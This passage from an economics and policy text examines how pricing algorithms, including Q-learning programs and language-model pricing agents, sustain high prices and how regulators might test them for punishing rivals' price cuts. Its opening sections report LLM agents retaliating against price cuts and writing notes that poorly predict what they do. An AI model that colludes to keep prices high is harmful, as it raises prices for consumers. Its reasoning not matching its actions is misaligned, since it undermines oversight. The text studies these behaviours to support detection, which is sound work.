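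An AI agent's prompt is part of its pricing policy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes sensitivity to plain-language instructions as a feature that distinguishes these agents from Q-learning programs. When Tran and Yu added a low "reference price" to the prompts of 19 pricing policies they had trained, 12 of the policies adopted that price and kept to it instead of following what they had learned. An examiner who tidied up a firm's prompt before testing could therefore be testing a different algorithm from the one the firm uses. A firm can also edit its prompt in a minute, so a saved copy may become outdated much sooner than a copy of a Q-learning table.

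Many agents also write notes to themselves. In the experiments in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four firms compete, and each agent replies with a price, a plan of at most 40 words and a short note on what it has learned. The next prompt includes the plan. In one example, the plan is to hold the price at 2.10 and, if any rival drops below 2.00, to match it within one round. An examiner who saved the model and the firm's instructions but deleted this plan would have removed the reaction to price cuts that she was testing for.

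Static testing of an agent's written plan is unreliable because what agents write is a poor guide to what they do. Tran and Yu found that the open-weight models they tested, whose weights anyone can download, mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, yet none retaliated. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses, and it did respond to price cuts. An investigator can use an agent's notes to decide what to test, but can't conclude from them that the agent carries out its threats.

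Randomness also makes testing harder, because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance and the same prompt can lead to different prices. If an agent charges less after a rival's cut, the examiner has to find out whether it would have done so anyway. Tran and Yu give both copies of a market the same "seeds", the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so the copies stay identical until the price cut changes what the agents read.

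This worked well for models that Tran and Yu ran themselves. With no price cut, the two copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of cases. For models reached through OpenAI's service, which does not guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer, the copies agreed in only 23% to 45% of cases. These mismatches make a test less precise but do not bias it toward either verdict, so the examiner can compensate by repeating it. Suppose the prices of two undisturbed copies typically differ by 10 cents, and the rival cuts its price by 10 cents. An average over 25 pairs would usually be within about 2 cents of the true response, which is close enough to distinguish a full match of 10 cents from a best response of about 4 cents. Repetition need not be expensive, as Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's service for their whole study.

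When a rival cut its price by 10% in Tran and Yu's test of GPT-5.2, the model lowered its own price by 1.01 times as much, compared with 0.37 for a best response. With a prompt that made only current profit count, it did not match the cut, which suggests that its reaction depended on weighing future profit. But the estimates were too noisy to show whether the cut was profitable, and prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu classify the model as punishing because of the size of its response. Under a rule that required the response to take back most of the rival's gain, the result would be unresolved, like that of algorithm B.

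Probing an algorithm with a price cut gives better evidence of punishment than a statistical analysis of ordinary prices. Earlier work on these agents had inferred punishment partly from the way one firm's price followed its rival's previous price, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern with an agent that considered only current profit. In their market, a best-responding firm cuts its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 times its rival's cut, depending on the starting price and the size of the cut, so the examiner has to recalculate this benchmark for each probe.

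An investigator can also test a language-model pricing agent by changing a sentence in its notes and seeing whether its prices change. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and co-authors reset pricing agents to an earlier point, inserted a written concern about price wars, and let them continue. Prices were significantly higher afterwards. Such a test can check whether an agent's price depends on how it expects rivals to respond. It is much harder to carry out on other programs, and a Q-learning program would need retraining. The experiment shows that a concern about price wars can raise an agent's price, but not that this concern explains the price the agent charged before the edit.

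An agency may be unable to obtain a copy of the agent. Many firms will use a model that runs on another company's computers, and that company may change or withdraw it before a case begins. Tran and Yu suggest testing such an agent in a replica of its market, or cutting prices in some real markets and comparing those markets with similar ones where nobody cut prices. They expect the results to be less precise. Cutting prices in real markets would also require a competing seller to cooperate, and that seller could lose profits if the agent retaliated.

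## What do learned pricing policies do when a rival's price is changed?

Most later work on learned punishment repeats or disputes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues. They put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market for similar products, where each could charge one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.93. Each program remembered only both firms' prices from the previous period. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. A session ended once neither program had changed its policy for 100,000 periods. The collusion index, computed from profits, averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions.

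### The forced price cut

The researchers then used an impulse-response test. After two programs had settled on their prices, they made one firm cut its price for one period to the level that maximised its current profit. They then let both programs follow their learned policies again and recorded how prices moved. The rival lowered its price at once, and the firm that had cut kept its own price low too. Both prices then returned to their old levels, usually within five to seven periods. The cut lowered the long-run profit of the firm that made it in more than 95% of cases.

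Calvano and colleagues interpreted this response as punishment partly because of its size. When both firms had settled at 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. After a small cut to 1.74, prices therefore fell much further than the initial cut. The researchers argued that this would be unlikely if the market were merely returning to a stable state.

In this market, a firm that maximised its current profit would charge 1.61 against a rival at 1.78 and 1.59 against a rival at 1.74. It would answer the small cut by lowering its price by less than 0.02, while the learned policy lowered its price by 0.24. A firm could more easily explain away its response to the larger cut used in the main test. If the rival cuts its price to 1.61, the price that maximises current profit is 1.53, almost exactly what the learned policy charges, so the firm could defend that price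 as ordinary competition. An examiner would have to reply that the firm's program had been charging 1.78 before the cut, when a competitive firm would already have been charging 1.61.

Two control experiments supported this reading. When the researchers reduced δ from 0.95 to 0.35, so that later punishment mattered much less, the profit-based index fell to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish price cuts, earned only slightly more than competitive firms, although other kinds of learner have reached high prices without memory. High prices in this market therefore depended on reacting to past prices, but the experiments don't show that the reaction had to be a punishment.

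Similar patterns appear in other simulated markets. Klein (2021) found high prices and learned punishment when two firms took turns setting prices. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learning programs in a simple market learn the one-period punishment rule, which game theorists call "win-stay, lose-shift". *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that programs choosing among four prices answered almost every departure with a price cut and then returned to their old prices. The pattern disappeared in a version where each program saw only its opponent's average price since its own last update.

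An early objection, made by Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) in *Artificial Collusion*, was that most of the 2020 figures were averages over many sessions, so individual sessions might have looked quite different. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, largely settles this point. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, froze the policies and tested each pair separately. Before the test, the collusion index, computed from prices, averaged 0.67. After a forced one-period cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average. Prices returned to the old pattern in 1,006 pairs, after about five periods on average, and the cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%.

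The pattern is therefore very common, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso deny that it shows a punishment scheme. The dispute is now about what else the same policies do.

### A price rise sets off the same price war

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars between these programs, although a cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one firm up to the price that maximises joint profit. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival lowered its own price in response, to about 1.51, and prices then returned as they had after a cut.

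This does not rule out a punishment scheme, because a trigger rule can respond to any departure, as the one-period rule does. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour is "admissible in equilibrium". If each program prices low after any disturbance, the other would only lose customers by keeping its price high.

The 2020 article by Calvano and colleagues already contained a sign of this. They traced what two learned policies did from every possible starting point and found that prices first fell and then climbed, even when both firms had moved away from their usual prices at once. The policies roughly amount to a rule that charges the settled price if both firms charged it last period and a low price otherwise. Such a rule punishes price cuts, but it responds the same way to any other departure from the settled price.

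Epivent and Lambin report that some programs settle on outcomes worse for them than the competitive one and punish departures from those too, which is harder to reconcile with collusion. In one of their experiments, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe it, the available prices were lower than in the original market, and programs punished moves up towards the competitive price. Customers would benefit from that punishment, so an examiner who observes retaliation has to check the level of prices separately before concluding that the retaliation harms anyone.

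### Why do prices return?

Calvano and colleagues took the return to high prices as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. But two frozen policies with a one-period memory must eventually repeat themselves. Last period's prices determine this period's prices, and there are only 225 possible pairs, so a pair must recur after at most 225 periods. The market then repeats the same cycle, which may be a single pair of prices.

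What needs explaining is why the market comes back to the same prices as before. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 of their 1,024 pairs, all 225 starting points led to one price pattern. In those pairs, any disturbance at all would have ended in a return. They compared the trained pairs with pairs of tables filled with random numbers, which had learned nothing:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
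|---|---|---|
| Trials in which prices returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of separate price patterns per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Returns that ended well above competitive prices (price-based index over 0.3) | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Random pricing tables return to the old price in seven out of ten trials after a rival's price is changed, so the return is poor evidence of a punishment scheme. Training makes the return faster and more reliable.

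Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and treat the single price pattern as evidence against a scheme, because prices return to it from any starting point, not only after a price cut. This argument is less convincing. If two firms both use the one-period rule in the two-price market, all four situations also lead back to high prices, yet that rule is a textbook punishment scheme wherever it is severe enough to deter. The run of low prices on the way back costs the undercutter money, and the single destination does not explain why prices fall before they recover.

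Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's inspection of the tables is more informative. A program's table shows its next price for each price the rival might have charged. On a scale where 1 means that this list of prices rises in step with the best response and −1 means that it moves the opposite way, the average was 0.18, and individual programs ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. The reactions had almost no consistent order. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishing rules by hand into tables of the same size. One punished a cut for as long as it lasted, and the other punished it forever. Both worked as intended, so the programs' short memory does not explain why they failed to learn such a rule.

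The disorder probably comes from how the programs learn. As a program experiments less, it encounters little besides its settled prices and situations close to them. Its entries for other situations keep their starting values or reflect only a few trials.

### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues studied a version of the market with only two prices, the competitive one and the one that maximises joint profit, so that they could examine every possible policy. Each firm earns 0.338 if both price high and 0.223 if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 0.368 and its rival earns 0.118. Undercutting gains so little that a single period of low prices deters it whenever δ is above about 0.27, so the one-period rule works here, although it narrowly failed in Harrington's example.

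With δ at 0.95 and no experimentation, only three pairs of policies are mutual best responses for long-run profit: both firms always price low, both use the grim rule, or both use the one-period rule. Of the 1,000 simulations Den Boer and colleagues ran, about 41% ended with both programs using the one-period rule, 2.4% with both using the grim rule and 3.6% with both always pricing low. In the remaining 53%, at least one program could have earned more in the long run by changing its policy. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from a punishment equilibrium.

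They then constructed a pair of policies that passes the forced-cut test but is not an equilibrium. "Own" refers to the firm using the policy, and "rival" to its competitor.

| Last period's prices (own, rival) | Firm I charges | Firm II charges |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | high |
| high, low | high | low |
| low, high | low | high |
| low, low | high | high |

Suppose both firms are pricing high and an examiner forces firm I to price low once. Both firms price low in the next period, then return to the high price. Firm I gains 0.030 from the cut and then loses 0.115, so the cut doesn't pay. This looks like a successful punishment, even though firm I never responds when firm II undercuts it. Firm II could earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338 by always charging the low price, so firm II's policy is not a best response.

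This is a sound objection to inferring an equilibrium from the price record. It matters less for a law about individual algorithms, because firm II's policy does retaliate. If an examiner instead forced firm II to price low, both firms would return to the high price immediately and the cut would be profitable. Testing each algorithm separately would therefore flag firm II and clear firm I, as a unilateral definition requires.

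Den Boer and colleagues also worked out when punishing policies can emerge during training. While a rival is still experimenting often, its prices are mostly random, so there is little point in rewarding or punishing it. In their market, the grim rule can be a best response to itself only once each program experiments less than about 52% of the time, and the one-period rule only below about 29%. With their main training schedule, experimentation fell to those levels after 6,633 and 12,308 periods, and the simulated programs began to adopt each rule at about those times. When experimentation faded ten times faster, the share of pairs that ended with either rule fell from 46% to 16%, and when it faded a hundred times faster, to 1%. Two firms could therefore buy the same learning software and only one of them break the law, because their programs stopped experimenting at different speeds, a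 setting neither firm had thought about.

### Price cuts that would have paid

A forced one-period cut tests only one way of departing from a high price. To find the most profitable one, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one program's policy fixed and calculated exactly which sequence of prices would earn its partner the most long-run profit. That sequence earned 17.5% more on average than the partner's learned policy, with a median gain of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already following such a sequence, and both programs did so in only one pair.

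A single price cut can lose a firm money even when a longer plan would be profitable. Suppose, in the earlier example market, that a firm charging p against a rival's price of r sells 1 − p + 0.5r units at zero cost, and that both firms have settled at 0.90 and earn 0.495 each. If one firm cuts its price to 0.70, both learned policies then charge 0.75 and raise their prices together from there. But the rival's table also contains an untested entry that returns its price straight to 0.90 if the first firm charges 0.70 again.

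| Period | One cut, then the learned policy (own price, rival's price) | Profit | Always 0.70 (own price, rival's price) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.473 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.489 | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.473 |
| 5 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.525 |

With δ at 0.95, the single cut lowers the firm's long-run profit by 0.014, while charging 0.70 permanently raises it by about 0.09. The single cut is unprofitable partly because the firm's own learned policy keeps its price down afterwards. A test that forces a cut and then lets that policy set prices again therefore can't show that charging 0.70 permanently would be more profitable.

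Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither program ever tries the price cuts that would be profitable. Each program's estimates are accurate for the situations it encounters but untested in others. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

This appears to conflict with the 2020 article. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions both programs were playing a best response along the path that prices took. On average, the programs fell short of a best response by only 0.2%, and the researchers concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little from exploiting them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this calculation considered changing one price at a time from the settled path, with the program following its own policy afterwards. If so, both results can be right. There is some doubt, however, because Calvano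 and colleagues describe solving linear equations, which fits this reading, but also finding best responses to the rival's policy, which does not.

Different training could account for part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million periods and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 periods. When they retrained five pairs with no restarts and stopped only when the policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. A one-period cut was unprofitable in all five pairs. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but these results suggest the restarts are unlikely to have caused the whole effect.

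How much this matters depends on how strict a test a punishment must pass, and requiring that no plan can beat the scheme is a demanding one. A cartel of human managers can work well even if an elaborate sequence of price cuts would defeat it, as long as no member thinks of that sequence. A rival would also need to know the other program's table to calculate the best plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not claim that retaliation has no stabilising effect against simple cuts. In their pairs, the average one-period cut gained the cutting firm 0.035 and then lost it 0.208, almost six times as much. A law that prohibited any response that takes back most of the gain from a specified cut would probably catch most of these policies, although some of the 0.208 loss came from the cutting firm's own low prices.

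### Unfamiliar partners

The programs in these experiments learn far too slowly for a firm to train them in a live market. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, profit earned after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to a firm's total long-run profit, while the programs need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms would train their programs in simulations before using them, but those programs would then face rivals they had never played against.

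They took programs that had settled, gave them new partners and let them keep learning without experimenting. The profit-based index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered almost to its former level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) also re-paired learned policies, but with learning switched off and in a version of the market with 20 prices. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise the results, the re-paired policies returned to competitive prices on average. Eschenbaum et al. attributed this to overfitting, because each program had adapted to the quirks of one partner and could not apply what it had learned to another. When each program's only input was its own last price, collusion survived a change of partner.

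Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen version with 2,000 random pairings of their own programs. The price-based index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs charged less than the competitive price. The index still fell to 0.138 when the two programs had previously settled on the same price with their old partners. Unlike the new pairs, the original partners had matching reactions to everything other than that price.

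The programs did no better against simple opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested each program against nine scripted rules, and the index averaged 0.155. It was highest, at 0.22, against an opponent that always charged the price that maximises joint profit. The researchers also started each program at a high price against an opponent using the grim rule, which would have kept its price high forever unless undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut this opponent, permanently ending cooperation.

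They take this as evidence that the programs have no working model of how an opponent will respond. But the programs may instead have been following a rule of pricing low after any departure from their usual prices. That rule would also have produced low prices here if the starting price differed from the one a program had settled on with its old partner. The test therefore shows that the programs cannot recognise a new partner's offer of cooperation, but it does not show that they had no way to punish the old partner.

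Outcomes vary even more when the rivals are human. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* describes markets with both people and pricing algorithms, where outcomes differed greatly because people chose many different strategies against the same kind of program.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues accept that learning programs can reach high prices without colluding. In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), they call high prices "spurious" when these arise even where collusion is impossible or could not be an equilibrium, for example because the programs have no memory. They reserve "genuine" for cases where the programs have learned collusive strategies.

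Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, argue that the difference depends on whether a program experiments mechanically or at random. A program experiments mechanically if its designer starts it with entries that are all far too high. Each price it tries then earns less than its entry predicted, so the entry falls and the program moves on to another price. It may stop before it has learned what a lower price would earn. A program that experiments at random keeps trying every price in every situation. In the main 2020 experiment, random choice alone gave each entry about 20 trials. Calvano and colleagues maintain that such programs learn genuinely collusive strategies.

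According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, their evidence is the response to forced price cuts and the fall in prices when δ is low. The fall in prices offers some support, because programs that had failed to notice profitable cuts should not become much more competitive when the future matters less. It isn't conclusive, since δ also affects how quickly Q-learning replaces old estimates with new ones, as the 2020 article acknowledges.

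Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence in their pairs "incomplete". They consider the collusion genuine when judged against a one-period price cut but spurious when judged against the best plan. Lambin goes further in a conference abstract, calling the apparent punishment schemes entirely spurious. He attributes the high prices to the programs learning at the same time.

All of this evidence comes from small markets, and most of it from programs that store their policies in tables. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that their argument about inevitable repetition does not carry over to neural networks, which might learn real rules for responding to rivals. In their simulations, the price-based index also fell as more prices became available, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100, for the same amount of training. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit-based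 index of 0.70 with 100 prices when they let training continue until the policies settled. Part of the gap comes from the difference between the two indexes, because profits rise quickly as prices first move above the competitive level. In an example from Eschenbaum and Meylahn, a price exactly halfway between the competitive and joint-profit prices scores 0.5 on the price-based index and 0.70 on the profit-based index.

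Punishment was also weaker in the less stable markets that Calvano and colleagues tested. When a firm entered and left at random, the profit-based index dropped below 0.60 and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. Punishments tended to be longer and harsher with three permanent firms than with two.

### What this means for the prohibited property

Most of these policies would fall outside the follow-and-punish definition, which requires an algorithm to raise its price after a rival does. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs (about 94%), the responding algorithm lowered its price instead, even though the pairs' prices were on average two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced only one size of rise, so smaller ones might give a different figure. Still, a legislature that wrote "follows price rises" into the definition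 would exempt the best-known examples of learned punishment.

A definition based only on overreaction to price cuts would catch far more learned policies, but the result for the same frozen policy depends on the setting in which the examiner tests it. With the program's original partner, a forced cut produces a clear drop and recovery in prices. With an unfamiliar partner, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices already varied so much around the competitive level that the effect of the cut was invisible.

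The safest course is therefore to test all the firms' programs together. If the examiner has only one of them, the result can depend on the prices she sets for the simulated rival after its cut. In these simulations, both firms normally lowered their prices after a disturbance. If she instead returns the rival to 1.78 while the tested program is at 1.54, the program may hardly ever have met that situation in training. It might jump back to 1.78 or stay low for several periods, and neither response would be good evidence of how it behaves in the market. She would do better to run the test with several plausible price paths for the rival and rely on the results only if they agree.

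Changing the rival's price can also miss a scheme. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can learn reward-punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions. In these schemes, which Courthoud calls self-punishment, the low prices that make a price cut unprofitable come from the firm that made the cut. To detect this, an examiner would have to change the tested firm's own last price and leave the rival's alone. The programs that went on colluding with new partners in the experiments by Eschenbaum and his co-authors also saw only their own last price, and a ban on reacting to rivals would give firms a reason to use that kind of program.

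An agency could also try to break up the pairing, for instance by ordering one firm to retrain or replace its program. The re-matching experiments suggest that prices would fall at once, but only temporarily if the programs kept learning. The re-paired programs needed tens of thousands of periods to restore high prices, which is only a few weeks for firms that change their prices every minute.

No one yet knows whether a ban on punishing price cuts would lower prices for longer. If programs charge high prices because retaliation taught them not to cut, preventing retaliation should help. If they charge high prices because they stopped experimenting too early, programs barred from retaliating could still settle at high prices. Researchers could find out by retraining the programs with the prohibited behaviour blocked, which is the last step of Harrington's research programme. The closest test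 by Calvano and colleagues removed all memory of past prices, which brought profits close to the competitive level. But that corresponds to banning any dependence on past prices, which Harrington rejected for real markets.

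## Can algorithms keep prices high without punishing anyone?

Prices could stay well above the competitive level even if a ban stopped every algorithm from retaliating against price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a market in which one seller learns from experience, the other picks its prices at random, and customers pay far more than they would under competition. Other researchers have found high prices among learning algorithms that cannot react to a rival's price at all, and a regulator who tested for punishment would clear all of these algorithms.

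### A learner and a seller that prices at random

In the simplest version of the market, two sellers offer identical products that cost them nothing to supply. One customer arrives in each period and buys from the cheaper seller, paying up to $1. If the prices are equal, each seller gets the sale half the time. Prices are in whole cents. A monopolist would charge $1, but the competitive price is at most 2 cents, because a seller whose rival charges more than that does better by undercutting.

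The first seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the extra profit a seller would have earned by charging the best single price in every period. For example, over four periods:

| Period | Rival's price (cents) | Seller's price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

The seller earned 120 cents but would have earned 177 cents by charging 59 cents every time, so its regret is 57 cents. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per period shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does. One such algorithm gives each price a weight, raises the weights of prices that would have earned more in the last period, and picks each price with probability proportional to its weight.

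Calibrated regret, which computer scientists also call swap regret, is a stricter measure because it allows a different substitute for each price the seller used. Here the seller would have earned 196 cents by replacing each 50-cent price with 39 cents and each 70-cent price with 59 cents, so its calibrated regret is 76 cents.

The second seller draws its price from the same probability distribution in every period, whatever has happened before. It therefore makes no threat, because a threat requires future prices to depend on what the rival does. Its pricing would be legal even under a ban on any dependence on rivals' prices.

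Suppose the random seller is equally likely to charge each price from 1 cent to $1. If the learner charges 50 cents, it wins about half the customers and earns about 25 cents per period, which is the most it can earn at any price. A no-regret algorithm will therefore eventually charge 50 cents nearly all the time. The random seller makes a sale whenever it draws a lower price, and earns 12.5 cents per period on average. Customers pay about 38 cents on average, compared with at most 2 cents under competition.

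The random seller can earn more by choosing its distribution carefully. Suppose prices can take any value and the random seller charges p or more with probability c/p, for every p between c and $1. The learner then earns p × c/p = c at every price in that range, so it has no reason to prefer a low one. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just under $1 the learner's most profitable choice. The random seller then earns c × ln(1/c), which is greatest when c is 1/e, or about 37 cents.

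| How the sellers price (in cents) | Learner's price | Learner's profit | Random seller's profit | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitively | at most 2 | at most 1 | at most 1 | at most 2 |
| Random seller draws every price equally often | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 38 |
| Random seller uses its best distribution | 98 | 36 | 36 | 73 |

The last row comes from numerical calculations by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. Its profits are slightly below 37 because prices are whole cents. The sellers in effect take turns. In somewhat more than a third of periods, the random seller charges about $1 and the learner gets the customer. In the rest, the random seller charges less and makes the sale.

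### What the theorem proves

The theorem covers far more strategies than these two. The learner can use any no-regret algorithm, and the second seller can use any strategy that earns it at least as much as choosing every price equally often. Both sellers then earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit, however finely prices are divided. In the example, the second seller would earn at least 12.5 cents per period. Together, the sellers sell one unit per period at no cost, so the average price equals their combined profit per period and must also be at least 12.5 cents.

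The learner benefits because a rival must often charge high prices to earn much in this market. The learner could have undercut many of those prices with one fixed price, and the no-regret guarantee means that it earns about as much as it would have by charging that price.

The theorem assumes two sellers, at least 20 possible prices, a number of sales that does not fall as prices rise, and a long run in which profits count equally in every period. The learner must also be able to work out what each untried price would have earned. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for markets where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, provided that customers are sensitive enough to price.

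The proof guarantees only that random pricing earns a profit of at least 6/625 of the monopoly price. In the example, that is about 1 cent, which is no more than the competitive price. The claim of near-monopoly prices is based on the numerical calculations, which cover every grid of up to 200 prices.

### In what sense is this an equilibrium?

If the learner has no calibrated regret in the long run and the random seller uses its best price distribution, neither can gain more than a vanishing amount per period by switching to another algorithm, even one that makes threats. The learner faces a rival whose distribution never changes, so it can do no better than find the most profitable price and keep charging it. An earlier theorem by Deng and co-authors shows that no strategy the random seller could use against this kind of learner does appreciably better than the best fixed distribution.

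The sellers are therefore in equilibrium in their choice of algorithms, although their prices are not in equilibrium in any single period. When the learner charges 98 cents, the random seller could earn 97 cents by charging 97, but the learner would soon adapt and undercut it.

This adaptation deters price cuts much as a punishment would. If the random seller lowered its prices for good, the learner would lower its own, and the random seller would end up worse off. On a broad reading, the learner is carrying out a reward-punishment scheme. But every competing firm that studies its demand adapts in this way, so a law against it would ban learning what customers will pay. The result resembles Brown and MacKay's example in which a slow firm charges more because it expects a faster one to follow.

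Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use no-regret algorithms from a class that includes most of the standard methods. These algorithms favour whichever price would have earned the most on average so far. The bound on how long this takes includes the factor k³ᵏ, where k is the number of possible prices. For 20 prices, that factor alone has 79 digits. Prices may become competitive much sooner, but the theorem does not show that this happens quickly enough to be useful.

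Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that the outcome is not collusion, because only the random seller behaves uncompetitively. He argues that collusion requires choices by at least two parties, each of whom could reasonably have done something else. The learner is doing what any good pricing algorithm should do when demand appears stable, so nobody could say what it should do instead. A measure of calibrated regret, which *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) describes as the basis for an audit, would also single out the random seller. If that seller draws every price equally often against a learner charging 50 cents, it earns 12.5 cents, but it would have earned 49 by always charging 49.

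Hartline is right about who departs from competitive pricing, but this doesn't help a regulator looking for algorithms that punish rivals' price cuts. He accepts that it may be hard to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that simply prices badly, and concludes that ensuring competitive prices would require regulating both.

### Learners that never find out what a lower price would earn

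High prices can also arise when neither seller has chosen a clever strategy. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied Q-learning programs that maximized only current profit, so the prospect of later retaliation did not affect their choices. The programs still settled on high prices when they updated their profit estimate only for the price they had just charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that prices fell to the competitive level when the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not tried.

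In the two-price market, firms earn 4 each at the high price and 2 each at the low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns 6 and its rival earns 1. A program with no memory and no concern for the future needs only two entries, each an estimate of the profit from one price. If both programs have an entry of 4 for the high price and 3 for the low one, both price high and earn 4. This confirms the first entry and leaves the second unchanged, so without experiments they would price high forever.

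A program that updated both entries would calculate that the low price would have earned 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, its entry for the low price would rise from 3 to 3.30, 3.57, 3.81 and then 4.03, so the program would switch after four periods. Once both programs charge the low price, each earns 2 and would earn only 1 by charging the high price, so neither switches back. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that, in a class of price-competition games, Q-learning programs without memory that update every price can settle permanently only at the competitive outcome.

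This calculation requires knowing how demand responds to prices, and a firm may have bought a learning algorithm because it did not know that. The method also does not always make markets more competitive. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* cites a study of auctions with three unequal bidders in which updating every option reduced competition.

Abada and Lambin reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, Abada and Lambin's experiments and later theoretical work found that learning programs reached high prices when their ability to try different prices was limited, but not when they had full computational capacity. These programs had too little memory to threaten to punish price cuts.

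### When two programs make the same mistake

Occasional experiments may not correct such errors, even though a program that tries the low price against a high-priced rival earns 6. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Even if two programs experiment independently, their estimates can rise and fall together because each one's profit depends on both prices. They call this "spontaneous coupling".

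This example uses the same two-price market, with a learning rate of 0.1 and programs that take only current profit into account. Experiments have just pushed firm I's entry for the low price above its entry for the high one.

| Period | Firm I's entries (high, low) | Firm I charges | Firm II's entries (high, low) | Firm II charges | Profits (I, II) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00, 4.10 | low | 4.00, 3.90 | high | 6, 1 |
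| 2 | 4.00, 4.29 | low | 3.70, 3.90 | low | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 4.00, 4.06 | low | 3.70, 3.71 | low | 2, 2 |
| 4 | 4.00, 3.85 | high | 3.70, 3.54 | high | 4, 4 |

Firm I's price cut earns 6, but firm II's entry for the high price then falls, and firm II prices low too. While both price low, the low price earns only 2, and both programs' entries for it drop. Neither program tries the high price during this time, so their entries for the high price don't change. Firm I's entry still reflects what the high price earned when both firms charged it. Both programs soon go back to pricing high.

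An observer would see a price cut, a short price war and a return to high prices. Over the first three periods, firm I earns 10 instead of the 12 it would have earned by pricing high throughout. Yet neither program records what its rival charged. An examiner who tested firm II's program with a price cut would find a reaction only if learning were switched on, because a copy frozen in period 1 would charge the high price forever. A ban on pricing algorithms that punish would not cover this reaction, because it comes from how the learning algorithm revises its estimates.

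The starting numbers in this table were chosen to show the cycle clearly. Banchio and Mantegazza derive such cycles mathematically, using a continuous-time approximation of the learning process, and find that the programs cooperate most of the time but not always. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes their result as holding for moderate rates of experimentation. If the programs experimented often enough during the price war, the high price would earn them only 1, and its entry would fall.

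The cycles occur because a program updates its estimate for a price it uses often much faster than its estimate for one it rarely tries. Banchio and Mantegazza show that programs which update all their estimates at the same speed avoid the cycles and would price low in this market. They also prove that coupling can sustain the high prices found by Asker and colleagues. In a model of online advertising auctions, coupling led programs to divide the keywords between them, so a regulator who looked only for high prices could miss part of the harm.

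### Sellers that ignore their rivals

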